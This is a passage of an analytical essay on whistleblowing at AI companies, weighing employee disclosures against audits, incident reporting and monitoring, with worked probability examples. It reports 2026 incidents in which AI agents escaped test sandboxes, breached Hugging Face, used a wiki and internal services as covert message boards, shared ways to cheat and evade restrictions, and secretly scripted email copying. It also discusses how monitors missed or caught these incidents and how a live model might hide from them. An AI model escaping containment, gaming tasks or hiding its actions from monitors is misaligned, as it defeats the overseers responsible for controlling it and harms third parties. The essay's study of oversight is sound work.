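These terms are more cautious than the letter's title suggests. They would let an employee criticise the company in public at any time if she gave away no secrets, but they restrict how she discloses confidential information. If an adequate anonymous process exists, she should use it first, and she may go public only if it fails. If the company has not set one up, the signatories hold that she may go public.

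The proposed process would let employees report to the board, regulators and the independent organisation. The engineer would not have to go to her manager first, or wait for the board to fail to act, before telling a regulator about the sandbox. The signatories therefore ask for more than people who want employees to report internally first. Their proposal also gives companies a reason to build a good reporting system, since a company without one cannot reasonably expect employees to come to it first.

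The letter's weakness is that it relies on companies' promises. A company could adopt all four commitments and drop them when a competitor got ahead, and an employee might find it hard to enforce them in court. Grassley's bill would give employees an enforceable right, but it would not cover those who took their evidence to a newspaper.

### Going public as a last resort

One argument for protecting public disclosure is that the authorities may be unable to act in time. A regulator may have no power over the danger or no staff who understand it, and new powers can take years. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track a bill that would require advanced AI systems to have an emergency off switch. An objection from one senator, Rand Paul, who said Congress should understand the technology better first, was enough to stop it, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’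 bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Even if Paul was right about the bill, an employee who sees a danger this month can't wait for Congress to study the subject. Public pressure can work much faster, as it did when OpenAI backed down over its contracts within days.

However, public disclosure is irreversible. If the engineer publishes the sandbox logs, attackers and competitors can read them, and if she has misread them, the company can't easily repair its reputation. The signatories partly accept this objection, since they say employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. For example, the engineer could tell a reporter that tests continued despite unexplained connections, but keep the logs private.

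Deciding when other processes have "failed" is harder. A process should count as failed if no competent person examined the report within a reasonable time, or if the authority agreed that the danger was serious but had no power to act. The employee's continued disagreement should not be enough. Suppose a regulator examines the logs, consults an expert and agrees with the manager that the connections are harmless, but the engineer still disagrees. If her disagreement meant the process had failed, anyone who refused to be persuaded could use the last resort.

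The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who go public about a breach if they first reported it to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six months in justified cases. They may go public sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An engineer worried about a test that ends on Friday could not wait three months, and would have to rely almost entirely on this exception.

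Grassley avoids these difficulties by protecting only reports to supervisors, agencies and Congress. This makes it easier for him to reassure companies about their secrets, but it leaves out an employee who goes public after the right authority received her report and did nothing. The argument for protecting her seems strong if she discloses no more than she needs to. It is much weaker for someone who goes to a newspaper instead of a working regulator because the newspaper is quicker.

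### Warnings that give facts and warnings that give a judgement

Most public warnings from departing employees in 2026 contained few secrets. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in a series of X posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Earlier in the year, a safety researcher had left Anthropic to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in danger, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

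An engineer who tells an official that a particular test continued after the sandbox had let traffic out helps to detect a danger in the strict sense, because the official can ask for the logs and check. If she says only that the company is reckless, the official learns her judgement and little else. The news about OpenAI's exit agreements was similarly specific, because it exposed a document that people could read and a term that OpenAI could remove.

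Coxon made one claim that outsiders could partly check. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and that he said Anthropic was trying its best but was not on track to solve the alignment of superintelligence. This admission matters because of his position, but it doesn't identify a particular test that a regulator could stop.

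The weight such a judgement deserves depends on what the speaker could see. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data, so he was probably better placed to see how fast the models were improving than to assess how the companies contain them. He left Anthropic before his shares had fully vested. His OpenAI equity gave him a financial interest in that company's success, but he has since promised to give the equity to AI safety organisations. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested, though he could still be wrong. He found Anthropic's safety work sincere, and thought that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

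Judgements of this kind can still lead to action. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. A week after the resignation, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Within days of the posts, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI also said that development should slow down (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Coxon does not deserve all the credit, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already signed a statement in July about the possible need to buy time, and that summer's escapes had already alarmed many people.

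The clearest result was a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. Coxon, invited by the council's speaker, Julie Menin, testified that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council is also considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay.

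Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be no more acceptable than a 20% chance. When asked about the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, she said she had not been involved and that the company had strong policies against retaliation. Coxon's judgement had helped bring the companies before people who could question them in public, but their answers contained little that an investigator could use. The council would have needed to know which tests to ask about to get more.

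## The case for relying on audits and mandatory reports instead

A law could require AI companies to report every test in which a model gets out of its environment. Officials would then not have to guess which tests to ask about, and nobody would have to risk their job to reveal them. People who are sceptical of whistleblowing would put most of their effort into reporting requirements like this.

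In the engineer's case, an incident-reporting law would require her company to report the forbidden connections to an authority by a deadline. An auditor would review the company's records and might notice the same sandbox log. An independent evaluator, an outside organisation that the company allows to examine its models or safety practices, could run its own tests. Monitoring software would scan the traffic in real time and alert someone on duty.

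The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives since July 2026, combines several of these checks. It would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

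### Why sceptics would not build on whistleblowers

Whistleblowing depends on someone being willing to take a personal risk at the right moment. Kokotajlo was willing to risk his equity, but a safety system can't rely on whoever reads a worrying log to do the same.

Employees also tend to speak up late. The engineer has to become worried, raise the problem with her manager and conclude that he won't listen, and by then the test may be over. Coxon made his accusations about two months after the Hugging Face breach. Under a reporting duty, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the event, whether or not any employee is worried about it.

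Even when an employee reports a problem, the report may cover only part of what happened. The engineer can describe the connections but may not know what instructions the model had or what it did once it was outside. An auditor with access to all the records could put these together.

The newest argument is that people witness less of the work as AI agents do more of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, the records of what models wrote and did. Reading them at one a minute would take more than 4,000 people a full working year.

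So far, the agents have not replaced the missing human witnesses. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face breach for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, about 1,200 agents were involved and at least three considered whether to warn people. METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

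### How many reports would be true

Even a brave and punctual employee can be wrong, and officials have to deal with the mistaken reports as well. Suppose that employees of AI companies suspect a danger in 1,000 situations, of which only 50, or 5%, are real. A real danger prompts a report 40% of the time and an unreal one 4% of the time. The authority receives 20 true reports and 38 false alarms, so the share of reports that are true is

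(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.020 / 0.058 ≈ 34%.

These employees are good judges, since they are ten times as likely to report a correct suspicion as a mistaken one. Yet only about a third of their reports are correct, because only 5% of their suspicions are. If 1% of their suspicions were correct, the share of correct reports would fall to about 9%.

Making reporting easier could make matters worse. Suppose that a new law raises the two probabilities to 60% and 12%. The authority then receives 30 true reports instead of 20, but also 114 false ones. If it has the staff to examine 50 reports and picks them at random, it would find about 17 real dangers before the change and about 10 after it.

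Triage, a quick sorting of reports before a full investigation, greatly improves the odds that a report reaching investigators is true. If an expert briefly reviews the original 58 reports and keeps 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, about 70% of those that reach investigators will be true. However, the expert will also have discarded reports of two real dangers.

A second reporter helps even more if she decides independently. Suppose a colleague sees the same evidence and decides separately, with the same probabilities. Both report 16% of the real dangers but only 0.16% of the unreal ones, so about 84% of the dangers that both report are real. However, an authority that always waited for the second report would ignore 12 of the 20 real dangers that the first employee had reported. Colleagues also talk to each other, and if the second employee copies the first employee half of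 the time, the share that are real drops to about 41%, not much better than for a single report.

| What the authority examines | Real dangers | False alarms | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every report | 20 | 38 | 34% |
| Reports that pass triage | 18 | 7.6 | 70% |
| Dangers that two employees report independently | 8 | 1.5 | 84% |
| The same, if the second copies the first half the time | 14 | 19.8 | 41% |
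| Every report, once reporting is easier | 30 | 114 | 21% |

Whether 34% is a bad figure depends on how much work it takes to check a report. An official with no technical staff may struggle with 38 false alarms, while a company can handle millions when software sorts them. For example, the first stage of Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Its model Claude then reviewed them, and the search found only the four incidents that the company already knew about. OpenAI likewise sets the first layer of its monitoring to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, which later layers sort out, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

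### Who found the incidents of 2026

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 provide a rough test of which checks find what.

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In May an agent found that it could write files into Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to the test machines, and other agents began using it as a message board (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). A week later the agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage.

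Hugging Face still disclosed the breach first, on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its involvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Willison says OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and found that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

OpenAI's staff and its software had both detected part of the problem, but the response failed. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The alert of 27 June was what a monitoring tool should produce, so the episode weakens the case for relying on monitoring alone. It better supports a legal duty to report. If the law had required OpenAI to report any unauthorised internet access within, say, three days, an authority could have known about the problem in May.

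Outside researchers uncovered the next incident. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki for programmers, where OpenAI's agents had been sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. The researchers didn't need an audit or an informant because the agents had posted their messages on a public site.

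But no one could tell from the edits what OpenAI knew. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. The day after the story appeared, the company acknowledged that its disclosure practices needed to expand and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*).

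The best evidence for outside evaluation comes from Anthropic. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling files to share with METR, Anthropic came across transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth case, from January. METR did not find this case, but Anthropic might not have looked there if it hadn't had to prepare the files.

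Reporting deadlines would have helped too. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, attributed the known breakouts to a single cluster of testing in May and June, under procedures the company had since dropped.

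OpenAI has become more forthcoming since then. In September it disclosed six more incidents and a framework for future disclosures (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*). In November it described an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*), an incident that outsiders could not easily have found.

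None of these accounts describes an employee exposing an incident by reporting it to an authority. The events of 2026 therefore support the sceptics fairly well on who finds breakouts. Insiders made a narrower contribution by telling reporters that the company had known about the wiki and said nothing.

### What a replay can show

OpenAI made its strongest claim for monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October 2026. The company replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

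The replay suggests that the agents' behaviour looked suspicious long before they reached Hugging Face, and that the current monitors can recognise it. It is much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, because OpenAI knew how this one had unfolded when it improved them, and a different escape may leave different traces. The recorded agents also could not react to the monitors, while a live model that noticed them might hide what it was doing.

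A replay of one incident also leaves out false alarms. To estimate those, OpenAI would have to run the same monitors on ordinary traffic and count the alerts that responders would have to handle. A replay can't show what the responders would do, either. OpenAI believes they would have had time to interrupt the agents, but on 27 June its staff received a real alert and let the evaluation continue. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that nobody has published an independent validation of the result.

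A real case in September is better evidence because the responders had to decide what to do about a live model, though this too is OpenAI's own account. A model in a training run reached the internet through DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning.

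Monitoring also lets a company estimate what it misses, whereas nobody has an equally good way to count the employees who saw a danger and stayed silent. OpenAI sends its second monitoring layer a random 5% of the traffic that the first layer classifies as harmless. If the first layer misses all 60 instances of some behaviour, the chance that the second layer checks at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. For a behaviour that occurs once, the chance is 5%. The most sensitive traffic skips the first layer and goes straight to the second.

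### What audits and company reports miss

Defenders of whistleblowing reply that these checks depend on the company's honesty more than they appear to. An auditor sees the records the company shows him. Anthropic overlooked a set of its own transcripts even when it was trying to find every incident. A company that wanted to hide an incident could leave out the relevant files, and the auditor might never learn they existed.

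Mandatory reports have a similar weakness, because the company at fault writes them. Someone there must first decide that an event counts as an incident. The staff who saw no need to stop the evaluation on 27 June might well have seen no need to report it either. The report may also be incomplete. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach described models trying to obtain the answers to a test. Hugging Face's own investigation then reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. OpenAI later added that its models had compromised accounts on four other services (The Decoder, *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*, 2026). OpenAI's account may have been incomplete only because it was still investigating. But Hugging Face had logs to check the account against,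 and no victim can do that when a danger stays inside the company.

Monitoring software works only where someone has switched it on. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the fault lay in a human decision about where to use them. Twenty House Democrats wrote in October that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier, and that OpenAI's August reply to Congress had not mentioned this (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

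Severe penalties for false reports, which the sceptics could propose, deter a company only if it thinks it could be caught. If hiding an incident saves the company $10 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the fine must exceed $200 million to make honesty cheaper. If employees who can safely talk to the regulator raise that chance to 25%, a fine of just over $40 million is enough.

Employees' reports can also help an auditor decide where to look. In the example above, an auditor who picked 20 of the 1,000 suspected dangers at random would find one real danger on average. An auditor who picked 20 from the employees' reports would find about seven, because 34% of those reports identify real dangers.

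For audits to work, staff must be able to speak to outside evaluators without fearing for their jobs. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been a point of contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI maintains that the three mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders exceeded their job mandates. If other employees think talking to an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will hear mostly what management wants to tell them.

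Despite this reply, software is still a better main way to find a leaking sandbox than whistleblowing, because it will usually detect the traffic sooner. An employee is more useful when someone has switched the software off, ignored its alert or left the incident out of a report.

### Whistleblowers as a check on international agreements

Governments that agree to limit a weapon or a technology also have reason to doubt each other's reports, so researchers on AI agreements include whistleblowers among the ways to detect violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil, Tom Reed, Jack Miller and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs and secret data centres. It groups whistleblowers with satellite images and energy monitoring as methods that need little or no access from the suspected country. *Verifying International Agreements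 on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent approaches. Some use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and others rely on personnel, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

The idea is older than AI. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project, argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should make it every citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international body. He called this societal verification.

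The Soviet biological weapons programme shows why a treaty might need information from insiders. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, which had no inspection system, and then built a vast secret programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Satellite photographs of his institute could not show what the scientists were growing inside. Data centres pose a similar difficulty, because a forbidden training run and a permitted one may look the same from above.

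Informants can also mislead a government disastrously. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his story to argue for invading Iraq in 2003. He later admitted making it up. American intelligence agencies had hardly any direct access to him before the war. An international body that received reports from AI staff would need to be able to question them and check their claims against chip records or an inspection before any government acted.

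Protecting these people would be harder than protecting an employee from her company. Employment law does little for someone whose government considers her report to a foreign body treason, so an agreement might have to offer her asylum. Technical verification may advance sooner. Liccardo plans a bill that would let American AI labs, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared testing protocols and verification methods.

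## Have AI companies acted on concerns raised inside?

The earlier worked example used a made-up probability of 0.2 that management would understand a report and act on it. The case for reporting inside the company first depends heavily on the real probability, which nobody outside the companies knows. Only a few cases are public, most of them from OpenAI, and the evidence for them ranges from emails that journalists have read to one person's account that the company disputes.

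### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the best documented case, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September 2026.

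The newspaper's reporters saw messages in which the employees raised the problem, so it is hard to doubt that they raised it. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who are unnamed because they did not have permission to speak. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster". As quoted, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange.

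The newspaper reports that OpenAI executives replied to the two employees, although according to its headline the company ignored them. The reply is worse news for internal reporting than a lost email would be. A technical adviser could have explained the warning if the executives had misunderstood it, but they cited the schedule, and the newspaper mentions no argument from them that the danger was small.

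OpenAI had a technical reason for running the tests without the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. Metz and Stone report that it wanted to see how far the models could go, and testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But this only justifies switching off software that blocks the model. A monitor that alerts a person doesn't affect the test result until that person steps in, so the monitoring the employees asked for might have taken time and computing power but would not have spoiled the test.

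It is less certain that better monitoring would have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who has been questioning the company since August, pointed out in a letter of 2 September that its security systems flagged suspicious activity again on 5 July and the evaluations still continued (Casar, 2026). OpenAI might have responded to more alerts the same way. If the staff on call knew that executives wanted the tests finished quickly, they had a reason to let the tests continue, though nobody has shown that this was their motive.

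Two employees also told The New York Times that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing, and had asked about vulnerabilities in software that OpenAI used for day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly each time. Since they described some responses as slow, OpenAI may still have dealt with some of the concerns.

Members of Congress have tried to find out more. Casar complained in September that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent 11 more sets of questions, due by 13 November. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, according to Constantin. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, but this reveals little because a letter from members of Congress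 can't compel one.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Of the two, only ignoring signs would count against internal reporting, because it would mean someone had noticed them. No court has yet tested these allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it will keep working constructively with the attorney general. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could demand executives'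 emails and question the executives under oath.

### The safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January

The senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotica. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), in which the campaign group Demand Progress summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, not for her concerns, and that she calls the accusation "absolutely false".

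The timing of the dismissal, which Sayidali and colleagues stress, can't settle the dispute. A dismissal soon after an objection is consistent with retaliation, but an executive whose job is to raise safety objections will almost always have raised one recently.

The dispute about motive also leaves open whether anyone at OpenAI checked the child-exploitation safeguards after she criticised them. OpenAI could have had good grounds to dismiss her and still have been wrong about the safeguards. It could show whether it checked them by publishing what it did about her warning, without discussing her conduct.

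When Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, he made the broader accusation that they had "ignored internal and external safety warnings" and put children at great risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). This is also only an allegation. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI responded to a group of state lawsuits over ChatGPT by saying it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

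Meta faces a similar complaint. Demand Progress cites a Reuters report that Meta employees warned about letting users under 18 use romantic chatbots, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rejected parental controls. The warnings became public through a lawsuit by New Mexico. Meta accused the state of quoting company documents selectively.

### Earlier cases at Microsoft and OpenAI

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tried nearly every available reporting channel within about three months. In December 2023 he told Microsoft that he had found a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. When he heard nothing, he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw the model. He says Microsoft's legal department then demanded that he delete the letter,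 which he did.

In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. By then his main complaint was that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image tool, produced violent and sexualised pictures even from fairly harmless prompts.

Microsoft and OpenAI both said that the technique Jones had reported did not get past their filters, and outsiders could not easily check this. His complaint about the pictures was much easier to check because anyone could type in the prompts. CNBC reporters did so and got similar images. Within days, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts. Jones had been asking Microsoft to fix the tool for months, so internal reporting had been slow at best. His letter to the commission became public the day he sent it, so it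 is impossible to tell whether Microsoft was reacting to the regulator or to the press.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, staff raised concerns that the schedule left too little time for safety tests, and executives went ahead anyway (Press Herald, 2024). A spokeswoman said that the company "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The testing may still have been adequate. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which tests staff wanted to run and had no time for.

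After a hacker stole information from OpenAI in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said that the company had accused him of leaking other information, but that his dismissal was politically motivated, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI said that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that it had dealt with the theft and told the board about it before he joined.

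The public does not know what the directors did with the memo. Two years later, The New York Times reports, researchers at the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems that could have let them read employees' Slack messages. Any improvements the board made in response to the memo were not enough to stop them, but this is weak evidence against the board because security researchers find serious flaws at well-defended companies too.

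Hacktron's experience also shows how OpenAI treats a report that is easy to verify. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, first wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. The report sat in the official programme for such reports until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500.

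These people were not employees, but their reports went to the same organisation and seem to have been more effective than the warning about monitoring. They could demonstrate the flaws, and OpenAI could fix them without moving a launch date. The Objective-See case also suggests that knowing the right person can matter more than having an official channel, which puts junior employees with few contacts at a disadvantage.

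### When companies did act

The clearest success on record happened at OpenAI. On 28 September 2026, the company said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to The New York Times. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

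This was an expensive decision, and it shows that OpenAI's researchers can stop a launch. But it came two months after the Hugging Face breach, while Congress, regulators and the press were watching, and only days after OpenAI disclosed that another model had got past new safeguards. The executives might have responded differently if they had seen the same test results in May. It is also unclear whether anyone had to object. If the testers reported a bad result and the executives accepted it, the ordinary review process worked and no one needed to blow the whistle.

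Some of the best evidence in favour of OpenAI's internal culture comes from people with a grievance against the company. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were dismissed for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The researchers then wrote to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until the previous week, "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". People who have just lost their jobs rarely praise their former employer, but these researchers had a reason to describe the past warmly, since it made their dismissal look like a break with it.

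They also said that Tomek Korbak co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy. Mikita Balesni says in the article by Koch and two other advocates that he worked with senior executives and the board to broker a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. In addition, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A climate of fear would probably have produced fewer signatures, although signing is also safer in a large group because no company can easily fire 394 people.

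These accounts are compatible with the story of the two employees who asked for monitoring. OpenAI may have welcomed open argument about research and strategy but resisted a safety measure that would delay a release. Defenders and critics of internal reporting would both expect this, since a manager has little reason to suppress a concern that is easy to address. But a handful of cases from one company is too few to establish this pattern.

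The evidence from other companies is harder to interpret. Anthropic's pause in some evaluations last summer shows that it reacts to incidents, but doesn't show how it treats warnings raised before an incident, which employees need to know. Google changed its non-disparagement terms only after a departing researcher published the clause.

Google employees had an earlier and larger success in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The letter had reached the press, so the pressure was partly external. Google removed the promise about weapons in February 2025.

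### Why failures are easier to see

When a company acts on an internal warning, outsiders usually see no sign of it. Suppose the engineer's manager reads the sandbox logs, agrees with her and stops the test. With no breach or dismissal, she has no reason to call a reporter, and the company would rather not reveal how close it came to an accident. But a failure may leave a victim and a frustrated employee. For example, unnamed OpenAI employees spoke to Reuters about the German wiki, as Nolan (2026) recounts.

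This can badly distort the public's picture. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI companies receive 200 serious concerns in a year and act on 160 of them, or 80%. If the public hears about only 4 of those 160 cases but 10 of the 40 in which the company didn't act, companies will seem to have acted in 4 of 14 cases, or 29%.

If a failure is k times as likely to become public as a success, then

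true odds = k × observed odds,

where the odds are the number of concerns a company acted on divided by the number it did not. Suppose that companies acted in a quarter of the known cases, so that the observed odds are 1 to 3.

| How many times likelier a failure is to become public (k) | True share of concerns acted on |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 20 | 87% |

Nobody knows how often AI companies act on concerns that employees raise internally, so people who think companies usually listen and people who think they rarely do can cite the same cases.

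Assuming that k is very large would be too generous to the companies. An ignored warning tends to become news only if something then goes wrong or the employee leaves angrily, and most dangers never lead to an accident. The public is as unlikely to hear about an employee who gives up quietly as about one who succeeds. Companies can also publicise their successes, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

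Hindsight also makes it hard to judge executives fairly. Before a breach, they may have received twenty warnings about different weaknesses, all of which sounded equally urgent. Afterwards, reporters look for the one that came true, and the executives get no credit for the nineteen they were right to reject. An outsider should therefore ask whether a competent person examined the warning before management rejected it. OpenAI's executives also fail this test if they answered as the employees say, because a launch schedule is not evidence that the monitoring was adequate or inadequate.

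A biased collection of cases can prove that something happens, but not how often. The emails about monitoring are strong evidence that top executives can receive a specific written warning and reject it because of a deadline. For a catastrophic danger, one such rejection may matter more than how often companies act on warnings, because a company could act on 99 out of 100 warnings and still have a disaster that acting on the other one would have prevented.

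### What staff think of their channels

A survey could avoid some of this bias by reaching employees whose concerns never made the news, but the results published so far are too weak to correct for it. AIWI's interviews found distrust of internal channels but did not measure how common it is, and the unanimous answer in its survey was about the government, not the company.

Ganz and Koch also left out the number of respondents, which greatly affects how much can be inferred from a unanimous result. If 10 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, as many as 26% of their colleagues could still disagree, because a sample of 10 would then be unanimous about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). With 100 respondents, the 26% falls to 3%.

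Even this assumes a random sample. Employees who answer a survey from a whistleblowing organisation are probably more worried than those who don't. A much larger sample would not correct for this if AIWI recruited it in the same way.

The 1981 survey of American civil servants avoided this problem by sampling at random. If AI companies agreed, an independent body could survey a random sample of their staff. It should ask whether they know where to report a safety concern, whether they had one in the past year, whether they told anyone, and what happened next. The last two answers would give a direct estimate of how often management acts, including on concerns that never reached a hotline. Employees would still be judging their own warnings, so the survey would probably understate how often a company had good reasons not to act.

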